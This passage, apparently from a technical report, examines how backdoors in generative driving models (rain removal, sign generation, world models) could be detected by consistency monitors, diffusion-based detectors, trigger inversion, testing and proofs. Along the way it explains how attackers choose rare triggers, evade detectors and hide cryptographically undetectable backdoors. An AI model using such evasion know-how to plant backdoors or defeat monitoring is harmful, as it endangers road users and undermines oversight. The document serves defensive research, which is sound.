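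False alarms were common even with the best version. Seven of the nine unsafe paths in the reliable set contradicted the reasoning, as did 10 of 15 in a separate set of hazardous scenes. The other unsafe paths were consistent with the reasoning. Poisoning could make such cases more frequent, because a model that wrongly predicts an empty road may well output "the road is clear" and then drive on. Two outputs of the same model can contain the same mistake, so an independent observation of the street is a better comparison.

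### The objection from heavy rain

The check relies on the detector being able to read the raw frame. In drizzle, the detector finds the lamp in both the raw and restored images, so the comparison works. In a cloudburst, it may find the lamp only in the restored image, so the check seems to fail in the conditions where the network is most useful.

*HalluGen* (2025), a study of invented detail in image restoration, makes a distinction that shows how far the objection reaches. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the process that spoiled the picture, $y$ the spoiled picture and $\hat{x}$ the restored one. A restored picture fits the evidence if spoiling it again would give back roughly what the camera recorded:

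$$\mathcal{A}(\hat{x}) \approx y$$

A program can detect a conflict if the raw frame shows a blurred red glow and the restored frame shows a green lamp, because rain on a green lamp could not produce a red glow. If a drop covers the lamp completely, the recorded image fits both a red lamp and a green one, so the program finds no conflict. *HalluGen* concludes that such errors can be found only with the true image or outside knowledge. Heavier rain hides more of the street, so the program can check less of it.

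Most attacks rely on the same evidence that a monitor needs to detect the change. A network trained to turn red lights green must first detect a red light in the rainy frame. If the rain hides the lamp entirely, the network can only guess its colour. So whenever the planted behaviour depends on the lamp's colour, the frame contains some trace of that colour, and a sufficiently good monitor could find it too. The monitor's detector may still miss it, because the network was trained on rainy images and the detector may not have been. Training the detector on such images would narrow the gap. An attacker could avoid relying on this evidence by training the network to paint every hidden lamp green, but ordinary tests with covered lamps would reveal that behaviour.

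Checking a lamp's colour is also easier than finding the lamp. The restored frame gives the lamp's position, so the program only has to look at the same place in the raw frame. Suppose the raw pixels there average 140 for red and 90 for green, while the restored lamp averages 60 and 200. The stronger channel has changed from red to green, which is evidence that the restoration changed the light's colour, even if a detector would not recognise the smear in the raw frame as a traffic light.

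Tracking the lamp over several frames gives the monitor more chances to read it. If the monitor can read the raw lamp in only 20% of frames, and the frames are independent, the probability of at least one reading in ten frames is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. The true probability is lower because a drop on the lens can cover the lamp for longer than a second, though wipers and the movement of the car help. The monitor has to compare the raw and restored versions of the same frame, because a light that was red two seconds ago may really have changed.

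Other sensors can check some objects better than others. Radar works well in rain and can confirm that something is approaching, so it helps in the case of the vanishing rider. For a traffic light, the car has to rely on cameras and on indirect signs, such as crossing traffic that is still moving or a radio broadcast of the light's state. Reading lights in very heavy rain is therefore the weakest point of the method, and a car without these indirect signs should treat the colour as unknown.

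### A picture that looks right and still misleads

In the rain-removal case, a person who saw both frames would notice the changed lamp. In *I2I Backdoor*, even that comparison would not reveal the attack, because the output looks like a successful restoration. When the trigger is present, the poisoned denoising network returns the correct clean picture plus a faint pattern calculated to make object detectors report things that are not there.

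The attackers did not need to know which detector the victim used. They calculated the pattern on one detector and tested it on three others, behind five different denoising networks. The attack succeeded on 68% to 87% of triggered images. On ordinary images, the detectors did about as well behind the poisoned networks as behind clean ones. Training the detectors to resist such patterns reduced the attack's success rate to between 45% and 60%, but also lowered the detectors' average precision by about three percentage points.

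A semantic consistency check could in principle detect this attack where a human reviewer could not. The trigger in the raw frame is a different pattern, designed to act on the denoising network, so a detector should find the false object only in the restored frame. However, a real car hidden by rain may also be detectable only after restoration. To limit false alarms, the check accepts new objects until other evidence confirms or refutes them, so it would accept the false object until lidar or radar showed that the space was empty.

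Which detector the monitor uses also matters. If the pattern fools the car's own detector but not the monitor's more robust one, the monitor finds no false object in either frame and reports no problem, while the car brakes for a pedestrian who does not exist. The comparison therefore has to include the outputs of both the car's own detector and an independent one. The same pattern will sometimes fool both, as the success rates on unfamiliar detectors show, but a disagreement between them would at least be a warning.

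*I2I Backdoor* aimed only to add false objects. A pattern that hid real objects would be more dangerous for people outside the car but easier for the monitor to detect, because an alarm goes off when the detector finds an object in the raw frame but not in the restored one.

### Checking generated pictures against the request

A sign generator receives a request rather than a street scene, so the developer can check its output against that request. Before any generated picture enters a training set, the developer can use a classifier trained only on real photographs to test whether a picture requested as a stop sign shows one.

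In the variant of the sign-generator attack with the fewest marked pictures, about 27 of the 1,000 pictures requested for the attacked class showed a sign of another class. A classifier with 98.2% accuracy, like the clean ones that Aiken and colleagues trained, would wrongly flag about 18 of the 1,000 pictures in each class. The attacked class would then have about 45 flags, compared with about 18 for each of the others. Chance would rarely change the count by more than about 10, and the additional 27 pictures would all show the same wrong sign. Some classes are naturally harder to recognise, so the developer would need to compare each class with its usual error rate, but the pattern should still stand out. The developer also has more time for this check than a car has to recognise a sign.

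The same-class variant would pass the monitoring because its only suspicious feature is the mark, which has to be found by screening whole sets of pictures.

### Object permanence in predicted video

A world model's predictions are supposed to differ from the present, so the developer cannot require its output to match its input. The developer can still apply a weaker check based on object permanence, the principle that things continue to exist when nobody is looking at them. This check requires every road user in the recent frames to appear in the predicted frames unless there is a reason for its absence.

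Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres a second and a rider 40 metres ahead is riding towards it at 5, so the gap closes by 15 metres a second. If the model predicts four frames half a second apart, the rider should be about 32, 25, 17 and 10 metres away. As in the screening of training clips, a tracking program looks for the rider at the corresponding places in the picture. It raises an alarm if the rider is missing and nothing there explains the absence.

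Even clean video models cannot currently be relied on to respect this principle. In the world-model case, the clean model lost the yellow rider in 18.8% of the strict trials. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 300 questions about the permanence and solidity of objects, human ratings of the answers from 14 video generation models, and 1.5 million training examples to improve such models. Its computer-made scenes are meant for testing and training a model, not for monitoring one on the road.

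Each of those losses is a true alarm if the purpose is to keep the car from planning a path through a rider. If the purpose is to detect poisoning, a single loss is weak evidence. The poisoned model lost the rider about five times as often as the clean one, so a developer who had put the chance of poisoning at 1% would raise it to just under 5% after one lost rider.

Many losses together are more informative than one, so a company could collect the alarms from its whole fleet and sort them by type of road user. Out of 20 riders in yellow, the clean model would lose about four and the poisoned one 18 or 19. Sorting the alarms this way could reveal the trigger even if nobody had guessed it, but only if someone thought to sort riders by the colour of their clothes.

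The monitor can also wait and compare the prediction with what the cameras record next. This avoids having to judge where the rider might have gone, but it takes time. With frames half a second apart, a car at 50 km/h drives 7 metres before the first comparison and 28 before the last. Because the attack by Shuai and colleagues removes the rider from the first predicted frame onwards, the first comparison would reveal the error. The monitor could then mark the next prediction of the same scene as unreliable. For a simulator in a data centre, the delay does not matter. However, there is no real future to compare with the generated one unless the developer starts the simulation from a recorded drive and replays the same actions.

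### What the planner receives

All these checks can miss an attack because they examine the predicted video, while the planner works from the internal representation $H_{\text{fut}}$. In the world-model case, both the frames and the representation were wrong, but this may not hold for other attacks. An attacker who knew about the monitor might try to train a model whose frames still show the rider but whose representation leads the planner to treat the road as clear.

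The most direct way to detect a change of meaning is to check the representation itself. A developer could train a small network to read the positions of road users out of $H_{\text{fut}}$ and compare them with the latest camera frame. This network would have to learn from trusted recordings. Agreement would be reassuring, but it would not prove that the meaning is unchanged for the planner, because the network might use different features from those the planner uses.

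Researchers have already built detectors that work on the representation, although for ordinary errors. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks, such as walking robots and arcade games, and looked for signals that its predictions were drifting from reality. One signal tests whether a predicted state $\hat{z}$ survives being turned into a picture and back:

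$$u_r = \|\hat{z} - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat{z}))\|$$

A second measure tracks how much the predicted result still changes during the last steps of generation, and a third tracks how much predictions from different random noise differ. All three measures rose with the actual error on about 9,000 unseen sequences. They require no labels or further training. Fast scenes inflate all of them, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the amount of motion.

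The signals would probably miss a backdoor because they rely on gaps in the training data. Hansen and Wang argue that world models go wrong where they have too little training data, and there the model is uncertain. A poisoned model, however, has been trained on plenty of data about its trigger. In the world-model case, the model was trained on 2,613 windows in which yellow riders vanish, so it should predict the empty road confidently from any starting noise. The empty road is also an ordinary picture, so it should be largely unchanged after the conversion and back.

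The conversion test might be more useful against the attacker who makes the frames and the representation disagree. If the representation lacks a rider but the frame made from it shows one, converting the frame back should give a representation with a rider, and $u_r$ would be large. This would work only where the planner reads the same codes that the decoder turns into video.

*MEND* (2026) takes a similar approach. It calls a predicted state hallucinated if the real environment could not have reached it from the current state and action, so a road that empties in half a second is a hallucination. *MEND* scores the predicted state, flags suspicious parts, and either corrects them at once or records them for later training. In one-step predictions, the most suspicious fifth of the parts contained about a third of the total error, which is better than chance but would leave most errors uncorrected.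 The detector's formula also uses only the predicted state. An empty road is a valid state, and it is impossible here only because a rider was there a moment before, so a detector for poisoning would need both the predicted state and the one before it.

### Watching the generation process

Some detectors look for traces of a trigger in how a diffusion model generates an image, rather than checking the objects in it. They are the best-tested monitors for poisoned generative models, but researchers have tested them mainly on image generators and editing tools.

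*DADet*, by Yu, Ding and colleagues, examines diffusion models that take an image as input, for example to fill in a missing area. At each step the model predicts the noise to remove. When the input contains a hostile pattern, the errors in these predictions push in a similar direction, so they accumulate, whereas random errors of the same size largely cancel out. The picture therefore begins to go wrong very early. Two signs of this are that it diverges from the input image and that it turns out nearly the same whatever random noise the model starts from.

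*DADet* starts the model three times from different noise and stops after two of 50 steps. From each run it calculates a preview $P_i$, the finished picture that the model's current noise prediction implies. It then multiplies the divergence $D$ from the input image $x_c$ by the homogeneity $H$ of the previews:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\|P_i - x_c\|^2, \qquad H = \sum_{i<j}\frac{P_i \cdot P_j}{\|P_i\|\,\|P_j\|}, \qquad \text{DAV} = D \times H$$

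$N$ is the number of colour values in the image, and $H$ reaches 3 when the three previews are identical. If clean previews differ from the input by 0.3 on average and have pairwise similarities of 0.5, then $D$ is 0.9, $H$ is 1.5 and their product is 1.35. If a trigger raises the average difference to 1.2 and the similarities to 0.98, the product rises to about 10.6.

The threshold comes from 500 clean images, so the defender needs no example of the attack. The program discards the highest and lowest values until the rest lie close together, then sets the threshold at the highest remaining value. In tests with 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered images, F1 was between 98% and 100% for three kinds of backdoor.

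The planted pictures in those tests were a hat and a cat, which replaced everything the model was supposed to fill in. A recoloured lamp is a much smaller target. On the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models commonly use, the lamp in the PSNR example would add about 0.0012 to $D$ and at most 0.004 to the product, while the thresholds in the backdoor tests were between 1.1 and 2.6. The lamp might also not have appeared in the preview yet, because the previews are still blurred after two steps.

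The supplement to *DADet* reports a relevant test, although it used hostile inputs to clean models instead of poisoned models. To escape detection, the attacker tried to make the output resemble both a chosen picture and the original image. *DADet* still caught nearly all the attacks when the model's task was to produce variations of an image, but its F1 fell from 95% to 0 when the task was to fill in a missing area. Yu and colleagues argue that there was nothing left to detect in the second case, because the outputs looked almost exactly like clean ones. The disguised outputs had an FID of 17.2, compared with 16.2 for clean outputs and 59.5 for the undisguised attack.

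That answer is reasonable if the attacker wants to replace the whole picture. But someone attacking a driving system wants an output that resembles the clean one everywhere except at the traffic light, and such a change would barely affect FID. The images that *DADet* missed in the other task are consistent with this concern, since they stayed similar to the input and varied normally from run to run.

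*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) detects triggered inputs without access to the inside of the model. It adds a little random noise to an input, or random phrases to a text prompt, generates a picture from each version, and measures how similar the pictures are. A clean input should give varied pictures, whereas a triggered one should keep producing the attacker's picture. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was close to 1.00 for models that generate from pure noise and averaged 0.89 for models that follow text prompts.

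Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes clean outputs vary more than planted ones, and that it works less well when the attacker's images are equally varied. Restoration models also violate this assumption because their clean outputs barely vary. If someone adds a little noise to an image of a rainy street, a good network returns the same street each time, so high similarity can't be used to identify planted outputs. The homogeneity term in *DADet* has the same problem. The method would also require much more computation in a car, since processing four additional versions of each frame would mean 50 restorations a second instead of ten.

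A weak disturbance of the input leaves clean outputs too similar, but a strong one disables the backdoor that the defender wants to observe. *I2I Backdoor* adapted STRIP, an older detector for classifiers, to a poisoned denoising network. The test overlaid the suspicious image with each of 400 clean images and measured how much the outputs varied. Clean and triggered images gave almost the same results, apparently because the overlay destroyed the trigger.

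Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, avoid comparing pictures altogether. They compare the noise $\hat\varepsilon_t$ that the model predicts at one step with its prediction at the neighbouring step:

$$\text{TNC}_t = \text{MSE}(\hat\varepsilon_t, \hat\varepsilon_{t-1})$$

In clean runs, this difference follows a stable course. A trigger diverts the model towards the attacker's picture and makes the difference jump at some steps. The detector learns the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the difference from 500 clean runs, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds $\mu_t + k_t\sigma_t$ at any step. The factor $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 to 6, making the limit tight where normal runs fluctuate strongly and looser where they vary little.

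Across five attacks on a text-to-image model, *Backdoor Sentinel* was right 86.1% of the time on average, compared with 64.5% for *UFID*. The gap was widest where the attacker's change filled only part of the picture. On one such attack, *UFID* was right 50.9% of the time, which is about chance, while *Backdoor Sentinel* was right 93.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues explain that the rest of the picture stays as varied as before, which weakens any detector that depends on reduced variety. The same explanation applies to driving. They also tested an attack that trains the model to keep neighbouring predictions close together, which made detection harder but visibly damaged the pictures.

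*Backdoor Sentinel* is therefore the most promising of these detectors for small changes, but a distant lamp is smaller than anything in its tests. The lamp in the PSNR example covers 0.024% of the frame. If the difference between neighbouring predictions were 100 times as large there as elsewhere, the average over the whole frame would rise by only 2.4%, and normal frames may well vary by more. A developer could calculate the difference separately for a patch around each traffic light, though nobody seems to have tried this. In a patch of 60 by 60 pixels, the lamp would make up 6% of the area.

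The limits would also need to suit the conditions. When Wang and colleagues changed a setting that controls how closely the model follows its prompt, the old limits became unreliable, and new clean runs with the changed setting restored accuracy. A driving company might similarly need separate limits for night, rain and motorway scenes.

Of the three published driving cases, only the sign generator is a diffusion model. The rain-removal network produces its image without diffusion steps, and the poisoned world model predicts tokens. These detectors have little to find even in the sign generator, because it produces marked pictures from ordinary noise, with no trigger in the input.

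Detectors that compare a model's predictions at neighbouring steps may be more useful in driving simulators, several of which are diffusion models. *Backdoor Sentinel* was 96.5% accurate against one attack when the model took only 20 steps, and comma.ai's simulator takes 15. The detector's accuracy averaged 81% over two attacks on a newer image generator that learns a direction from noise to image, as rectified flow does. But a simulator continues a video in response to a car's actions, and much of each frame follows from the one before, so its predictions at neighbouring steps could behave quite differently from those of a model that draws a single picture from text.

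## Testing and inspecting a model before deployment

Developers have time to examine a generative model thoroughly before they install it in a car or train other software on its output. The word "verification" is used for three different ways of doing this. Behavioural testing runs the model on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. Inspection examines the model's weights and internal computations. Formal verification proves mathematically that the output has a certain property for every input in a defined set. This gives a far stronger guarantee than testing, but someone has to specify the property exactly.

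### How much driving would a test need?

Good scores on ordinary test data are weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. If a trigger appears in one frame in a million and always causes an error, a model that was right on 99% of frames loses only about 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that orders a loan classifier from an outside company. The bank can easily measure the classifier's accuracy on applications kept out of training, but such random checks miss wrong answers on rare inputs, and a dishonest company can build a backdoor that responds only to those inputs.

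A short calculation shows how much testing it would take to meet the trigger by chance. If the trigger appears in a share $p$ of frames, and the frames are independent, the probability of seeing it at least once in $n$ frames is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a probability of 95%:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If $p$ is one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million frames, or 83 hours of driving at 10 frames a second. A small test team could manage that in two weeks.

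Frames are not independent. A trigger that stays in view for three seconds appears in 30 frames, so a rate of one frame in a million means one encounter every 30 million frames. The test then needs about 90 million frames, or 2,500 hours.

An attacker can also choose a rarer trigger. Three unrelated features that each appear in one frame in 1,000 will appear together in one frame in a billion. For such a trigger, even the optimistic calculation gives 83,000 hours, twice the length of comma.ai's training video. A cartoon drawn for the attack may not exist on any street until the attacker puts it there, in which case ordinary driving will never reveal the backdoor.

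Simulation shortens the testing. Baidu reports that its simulator covers 100,000 kilometres a day. At 50 km/h, that is 2,000 hours of driving, so 83,000 hours would take about six weeks. But a simulator shows only what it has learned to generate or what engineers request, and the engineers do not know the trigger. A person or an automated check must also detect the fault when it appears. This is easier in testing than on the road, because the developer can run slow checks on every frame and, on a test track, knows the true colour of each traffic light.

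The sign generator needs much less testing because it produces marked pictures without a trigger. About a hundred pictures of the attacked class will probably include at least one marked picture, but the developer does not know which class was attacked and has to recognise the mark as a fault.

### Why access to the weights matters

Some backdoors are invisible to output tests and obvious to anyone who opens the file. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, describe a simple one. They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture. The attacker takes a clean generator $G$, adds a second generator for the planted picture, and puts a switch in front of them:

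$$G^*(z) = \begin{cases} G_{\text{target}}(z) & \text{if } z \text{ is a trigger} \\ G(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Without the trigger, the compromised generator produces exactly the same images as the clean one, so its quality scores don't change. But its file contains a second computing path and a switch that ordinary generators lack. If a supplier offers the model only through an online service, customers cannot inspect the file, which is the only evidence that would expose this attack.

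A more careful attacker hides the planted behaviour in the ordinary weights. Rawat and colleagues did this in several ways, with generators of handwritten digits and small photographs that produced a devil's face for one particular $z$. They then drew a million pictures from each poisoned generator and looked for the one closest to the devil's face. None resembled it, and in eight of eleven settings the closest picture was about as far from the face as the closest one from the clean generator. Sampling is weak because the trigger can be extremely rare. In an example from Rawat and colleagues, the generator produces the planted picture only when all 128 of its random numbers are positive, so the chance per picture is $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$.

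A developer who has the weights can search for a $z$ that produces a given picture, instead of sampling. The program starts from some $z$, calculates how each of its numbers affects the picture, and adjusts them step by step to bring the picture as close as possible to the given one. On one poisoned digit generator, this search reproduced the devil's face with an error of 0.002, while the smallest error on the clean generator was 821. This result overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the program was given the picture to look for. A developer who suspects that a generator of traffic scenes is poisoned would have to guess it.

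The search also failed on both GANs when the attackers had added new neurons beside the original ones, but inspecting the weights revealed the attack because those neurons left conspicuous blocks of zeros. Rawat and colleagues then planted a stop sign as a hidden output in StyleGAN, a large generator of human faces, without leaving such blocks. The attack took less than a day on one processor, compared with more than 41 days to train the original model. They conclude that no single inspection is enough and recommend combining several.

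Plain data poisoning worked badly on the GAN. The attacker had to supply at least 10% of the training pictures, and the planted picture then showed up in normal output. Poisoning about 5% or 6% of the data was enough for the rain-removal network and the world model. This is probably because a GAN's training data does not include the random numbers it later takes as input, so the attacker cannot use the data to tie the planted picture to a trigger. A restoration pair or a driving clip does include the model's input, and the attacker can put the trigger there.

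### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that activates a suspected backdoor. For each class in a classifier, it looks for a small pattern that makes the model assign every picture to that class. A diffusion model does not assign classes, so the search needs another criterion for success.

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, found one in the way attackers poison these models. A diffusion model normally starts from random noise with an average of zero. The attacks they studied add a fixed pattern to the noise, which shifts its average, and train the model to carry this shift from step to step until the planted picture appears. Elijah therefore looks for a pattern $\tau$ that the model passes on:

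$$\text{Loss}(\tau) = \big\| \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}[M(\varepsilon + \tau, T)] - \lambda\tau \big\|$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise; $M$ is the model's noise prediction at step $T$, the first step of generation; and $\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon$ is the average over many noise samples. The number $\lambda$ is the share of the pattern that should reappear in the prediction. An and colleagues set it to 0.5 for the most common type of diffusion model. The search needs the model's weights but no training data.

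Elijah then adds the recovered pattern to fresh noise, generates a batch of pictures, and measures the average distance between pairs of pictures and how grainy the pictures are. A poisoned model should produce the same clean picture each time, so both measurements are low. In a clean model, the pattern is just unfamiliar noise, and the pictures vary or deteriorate. A developer with only clean models for comparison can set the limits for both measurements so that, for example, 5% of the clean models would fail.

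An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 poisoned models, and it correctly classified between 98% and 100% of them as clean or poisoned, depending on the attack. They also simulated an attacker who knew about Elijah and trained the model to resist it, but this training failed to implant the backdoor.

The weak point is $\lambda$, because each attack leaves a different share of the trigger in the model's prediction and the defender does not know which attack to expect. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, remove the unknown share by subtraction. Let $e(\varepsilon, r)$ be the error in the model's noise prediction when the input contains the noise $\varepsilon$ and the trigger $r$. In a poisoned model, training pushes this error towards $-d\,r$, where $d$ is the unknown share. Since $d$ does not depend on the noise, it cancels when the program compares two runs:

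$$\text{Loss}(r) = \|e(\varepsilon_1, r) - e(\varepsilon_2, r)\| - w\|r\|$$

The last term, with a small weight $w$, keeps the search from settling on an empty pattern. The program needs the planted picture to construct the noisy input. Early in generation, however, the input is almost pure noise, so random values can replace the picture for the first 3,000 rounds. For another 1,000 rounds, the program uses the picture the model generates from the candidate trigger.

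TERD checks the recovered trigger rather than the pictures, measuring how far the trigger shifts the noise from normal with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. If the trigger changes only the average of the noise, by $r_i$ for each colour value, the divergence for that value is $r_i^2/2$. TERD calculates the mean and variance of these divergences over the whole image. A faint trigger that adds 0.5 everywhere gives a mean of 0.125 and a variance of 0. A small, strong patch that adds 5 to 1% of the values has the same mean, but its variance is about 1.55. TERD can catch both kinds because it flags a model if either measure is more than three standard deviations above the average for clean models.

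TERD made no mistakes in tests on 100 clean and 120 poisoned generators of small photographs. The search took 11 to 24 minutes on one processor, while training such a model took 30 to 54 hours. When Mo and colleagues weakened the triggers to a tenth of their strength, TERD missed some models, but the attack then visibly damaged the models' ordinary pictures.

A detector's score mainly reflects which attacks the researchers chose to test, and near-perfect scores have not held up in later studies. In tests by Mo and colleagues, Elijah recognised every clean model but only 52% of those poisoned by one attack. For another attack, it classified every model as poisoned, including the clean ones. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* then reported that Elijah and TERD work well only against heavy poisoning and simple triggers, such as a white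 square, and presented a new method with near-perfect accuracy.

### Elijah and the sign generator

Aiken and colleagues tested Elijah on their own poisoned generators of signs and of the small everyday photographs in CIFAR10. They knew which class they had attacked, so they gave Elijah more help than a real developer could. For each dataset and value of $\lambda$, they ran 15 searches, five for each of the three attack variants. They counted a search as successful if the recovered pattern made the generator produce marked pictures more often than it did without the pattern.

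| Dataset | Successes out of 15, λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 | Marked pictures without a trigger | Average increase in successful searches, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 13.3% | 32.6 points |
| GTSRB (German signs) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 13.5% | 59.8 points |
| CALISA (North American signs) | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 10.7% | 39.0 points |

Elijah did much better on the signs than on the everyday photographs, where its original setting of 0.5 failed every time. After finding a pattern, Elijah usually checks for pictures that are nearly identical. That test doesn't suit this generator, which puts a small mark on many different signs, so someone has to look at the pictures. The researchers' program could count the marked ones only because it was written to detect magenta squares.

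The procedure runs separately for each class and generates 512 pictures for each recovered pattern. With 40 classes and five searches per class, that makes $40 \times 5 \times 512 = 102{,}400$ pictures. A reviewer who spent one second on each would need 28 hours, or about 114 hours for all four values of $\lambda$.

Recovering the trigger pattern may not be worth the effort for this particular attack. Among 512 ordinary pictures of an attacked CALISA class, about 55 would be marked even without the pattern. Using the pattern raises the share from about 11% to 50% at best, which makes the mark easier to notice. But a developer who looked at 100 ordinary pictures from each class, 4,000 in all, would have about a 94% chance of seeing a marked one even if only 2.7% of the attacked class were marked. A program that compares many pictures and looks for recurring details would probably help more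 than a better search for the trigger.

### When the trigger is a rider

Elijah and TERD both look for a pattern in the noise a diffusion model starts from. Neither study dealt with a trigger that is an object in the street. The world model that Shuai and colleagues poisoned predicts tokens from camera frames, so it has no such noise to search.

A developer could search for a trigger by changing the pixels of a camera frame until a rider disappears from the model's prediction. This would probably succeed on a clean model too, because ordinary networks have adversarial examples, so the resulting speckled pattern would not be evidence of poisoning. The developer needs to restrict the search to things that could appear on a road.

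A developer can test a model for poisoning by inserting objects from a catalogue into recorded clips and running the model on each clip. For example, a catalogue of 12 kinds of road user in 10 colours, at 5 distances and in 4 positions, gives 2,400 combinations. Inserting each into 100 clips would require 240,000 predictions, which would take one processor about 67 hours at one second per prediction. The developer then counts how often each kind of road user vanishes from the predictions without a reason.

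The world-model results suggest that such a search could find the trigger without starting very close to it, because the poisoned model also lost blue riders and yellow bicycles about twice as often as the clean model lost yellow riders. In 100 clips, the poisoned model would lose about 34 blue riders compared with an expected 19, and chance would produce a difference that large only once in several thousand combinations. The developer could then test similar objects in more detail and see the rate rise towards 90% as the rider's clothes turn yellow. However, even a clean model may lose some objects more often than others, such as distant riders in dark clothes, so the developer would need a trusted model for comparison.

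For the rain-removal network with the cartoon trigger, the search could look for any content in a patch beside a red lamp that turns the lamp green. Finding a recognisable cartoon would be much stronger evidence of a backdoor than finding speckles. But in both cases the developer has to guess what harm the attacker intended, and a catalogue contains only objects someone thought to include.

### What a proof can state

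Formal verification avoids the problem of untried inputs by covering a whole set of them at once. A typical statement about a classifier $f$ and a picture $x$ is:

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \delta: \quad f(x') = f(x)$$

In words, changing each colour value by at most $\delta$ cannot alter the label. A program can prove this by calculating the range of possible values in each layer. If a neuron computes $2a - b + 1$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its result must lie between 1.5 and 2.1. The program passes these ranges to the next layer until it reaches the output. The ranges usually become wider than necessary, and in a large network they may be too wide to prove anything.

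The property that matters for a restoration model $G$ sounds just as simple:

$$\text{for every street image } x: \quad \text{colour of the light in } G(x) = \text{colour of the light in } x$$

Proving that a restoration model preserves the colour of a traffic light in every street image would require exact definitions of "street image" and "colour of the light" in terms of pixels, and neither exists. No formula distinguishes a red lamp behind raindrops from a brake light or a reflection. A developer could use an object detector to decide, but the proof would then cover the restoration model and the detector together, and would include the detector's errors, such as mistaking a shop sign for a green light. It is harder still to specify what a world model must preserve, since a rider may legitimately leave the scene.

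The developer can prove a narrower statement about one recorded frame in which the lamp's position is known. If each colour value changes by at most 2 out of 255, red remains stronger than green in the restored lamp. The proof does not cover the cartoon trigger, which changes the pixels far more.

To cover the cartoon, the developer would have to allow any content in a patch of, say, 50 by 50 pixels beside the lamp. That leaves 7,500 colour values free, and the calculated ranges would probably be too wide. The proof might also fail for a clean network, because some speckled patch could make it turn the lamp green too. A failed proof would therefore not be evidence of poisoning, and a successful one would apply only to that frame and position. Formal proof is more realistic for the simple rules around the network, such as one forbidding the car to enter a junction because of a green light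 that only the restored image shows.

### Backdoors that provably escape inspection

Testing and inspection also have mathematical limits. Goldwasser and colleagues studied a dishonest trainer who delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change the classifier's answer for any input by altering the input slightly. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient program's computing time grows only moderately with the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

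One way of building a backdoor works for any classifier, but hides the backdoor only from someone who can run the classifier but not look inside it. The trainer adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, and changes the answer if it does. Nobody can forge the signature without the private key, so a tester cannot find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ, no matter how they choose the test inputs.

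The other constructions also withstand inspection. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the inspector may see every weight and all the training data. The trainer uses the correct training method on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the network's first layer. To detect this, an inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. However, the proof covers only networks that, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, have a single layer with weights drawn from a known random distribution.

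Where such a backdoor exists, it also limits what a proof of robustness can achieve. A fast program that examined finished classifiers, certified the clean ones and never certified a backdoored one would tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out. Any fast program that never certifies a backdoored classifier must therefore also reject nearly all clean ones.

How much of this applies to driving depends on what the attacker controls.

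| Premise of the 2022 theorems | Attacker who can only alter training data | Attacker who publishes a generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the training process or the finished model | No | Yes |
| Can set the model's input exactly | Unlikely if the input comes from a camera | Unlikely, unless the attacker also controls the user's software |
| The model is a classifier | No | No |
| One layer with random weights (only for backdoors hidden from inspection) | No | Not in current image and video generators |
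| The inspector cannot solve certain hard mathematical problems | Yes | Yes |

The central premise of Goldwasser and colleagues' work does not hold for an attacker who only adds altered clips to a dataset. They thought that a backdoor planted through data would probably be detectable, because statistical methods had found such backdoors in classifiers. But every tool a developer has may still miss a backdoor that is detectable in principle. In the rain-removal case, activation clustering could not separate the poisoned pairs.

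Although the theorems are about classifiers, the signature construction should carry over to a generator. The result would be the switch that Rawat and colleagues described, with a signature check as its condition, and a developer who could not see the weights could not find it by testing. But a signature consists of exact numbers, which rain, the lens and sensor noise would probably corrupt before a camera image reached the network, so such a switch is less of a threat on the road than in a data centre.

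Several later studies have widened the range of networks that can contain such backdoors:

- Earlier work that *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* reviews can hide a backdoor in any neural network by scrambling its program cryptographically, but the method is still impractical.
- *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* itself extends the idea to trained image classifiers with many layers.
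- *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also deals with modern classifiers. It describes earlier backdoors in language models that no efficient program can activate without the key, even with full access to the weights, although an inspector might still notice that something is there.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives the strongest result on concealment, showing that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell its poisoned networks from unpoisoned ones. The result requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses an input of $n$ numbers to $m$, and that the later layers not magnify or shrink differences too much. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the statistical difference between the two kinds of network is about $\sqrt{m/n}$. If the first layer compresses a million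 numbers to 10,000, the difference is 0.1, and an inspector would guess correctly at most 55% of the time.

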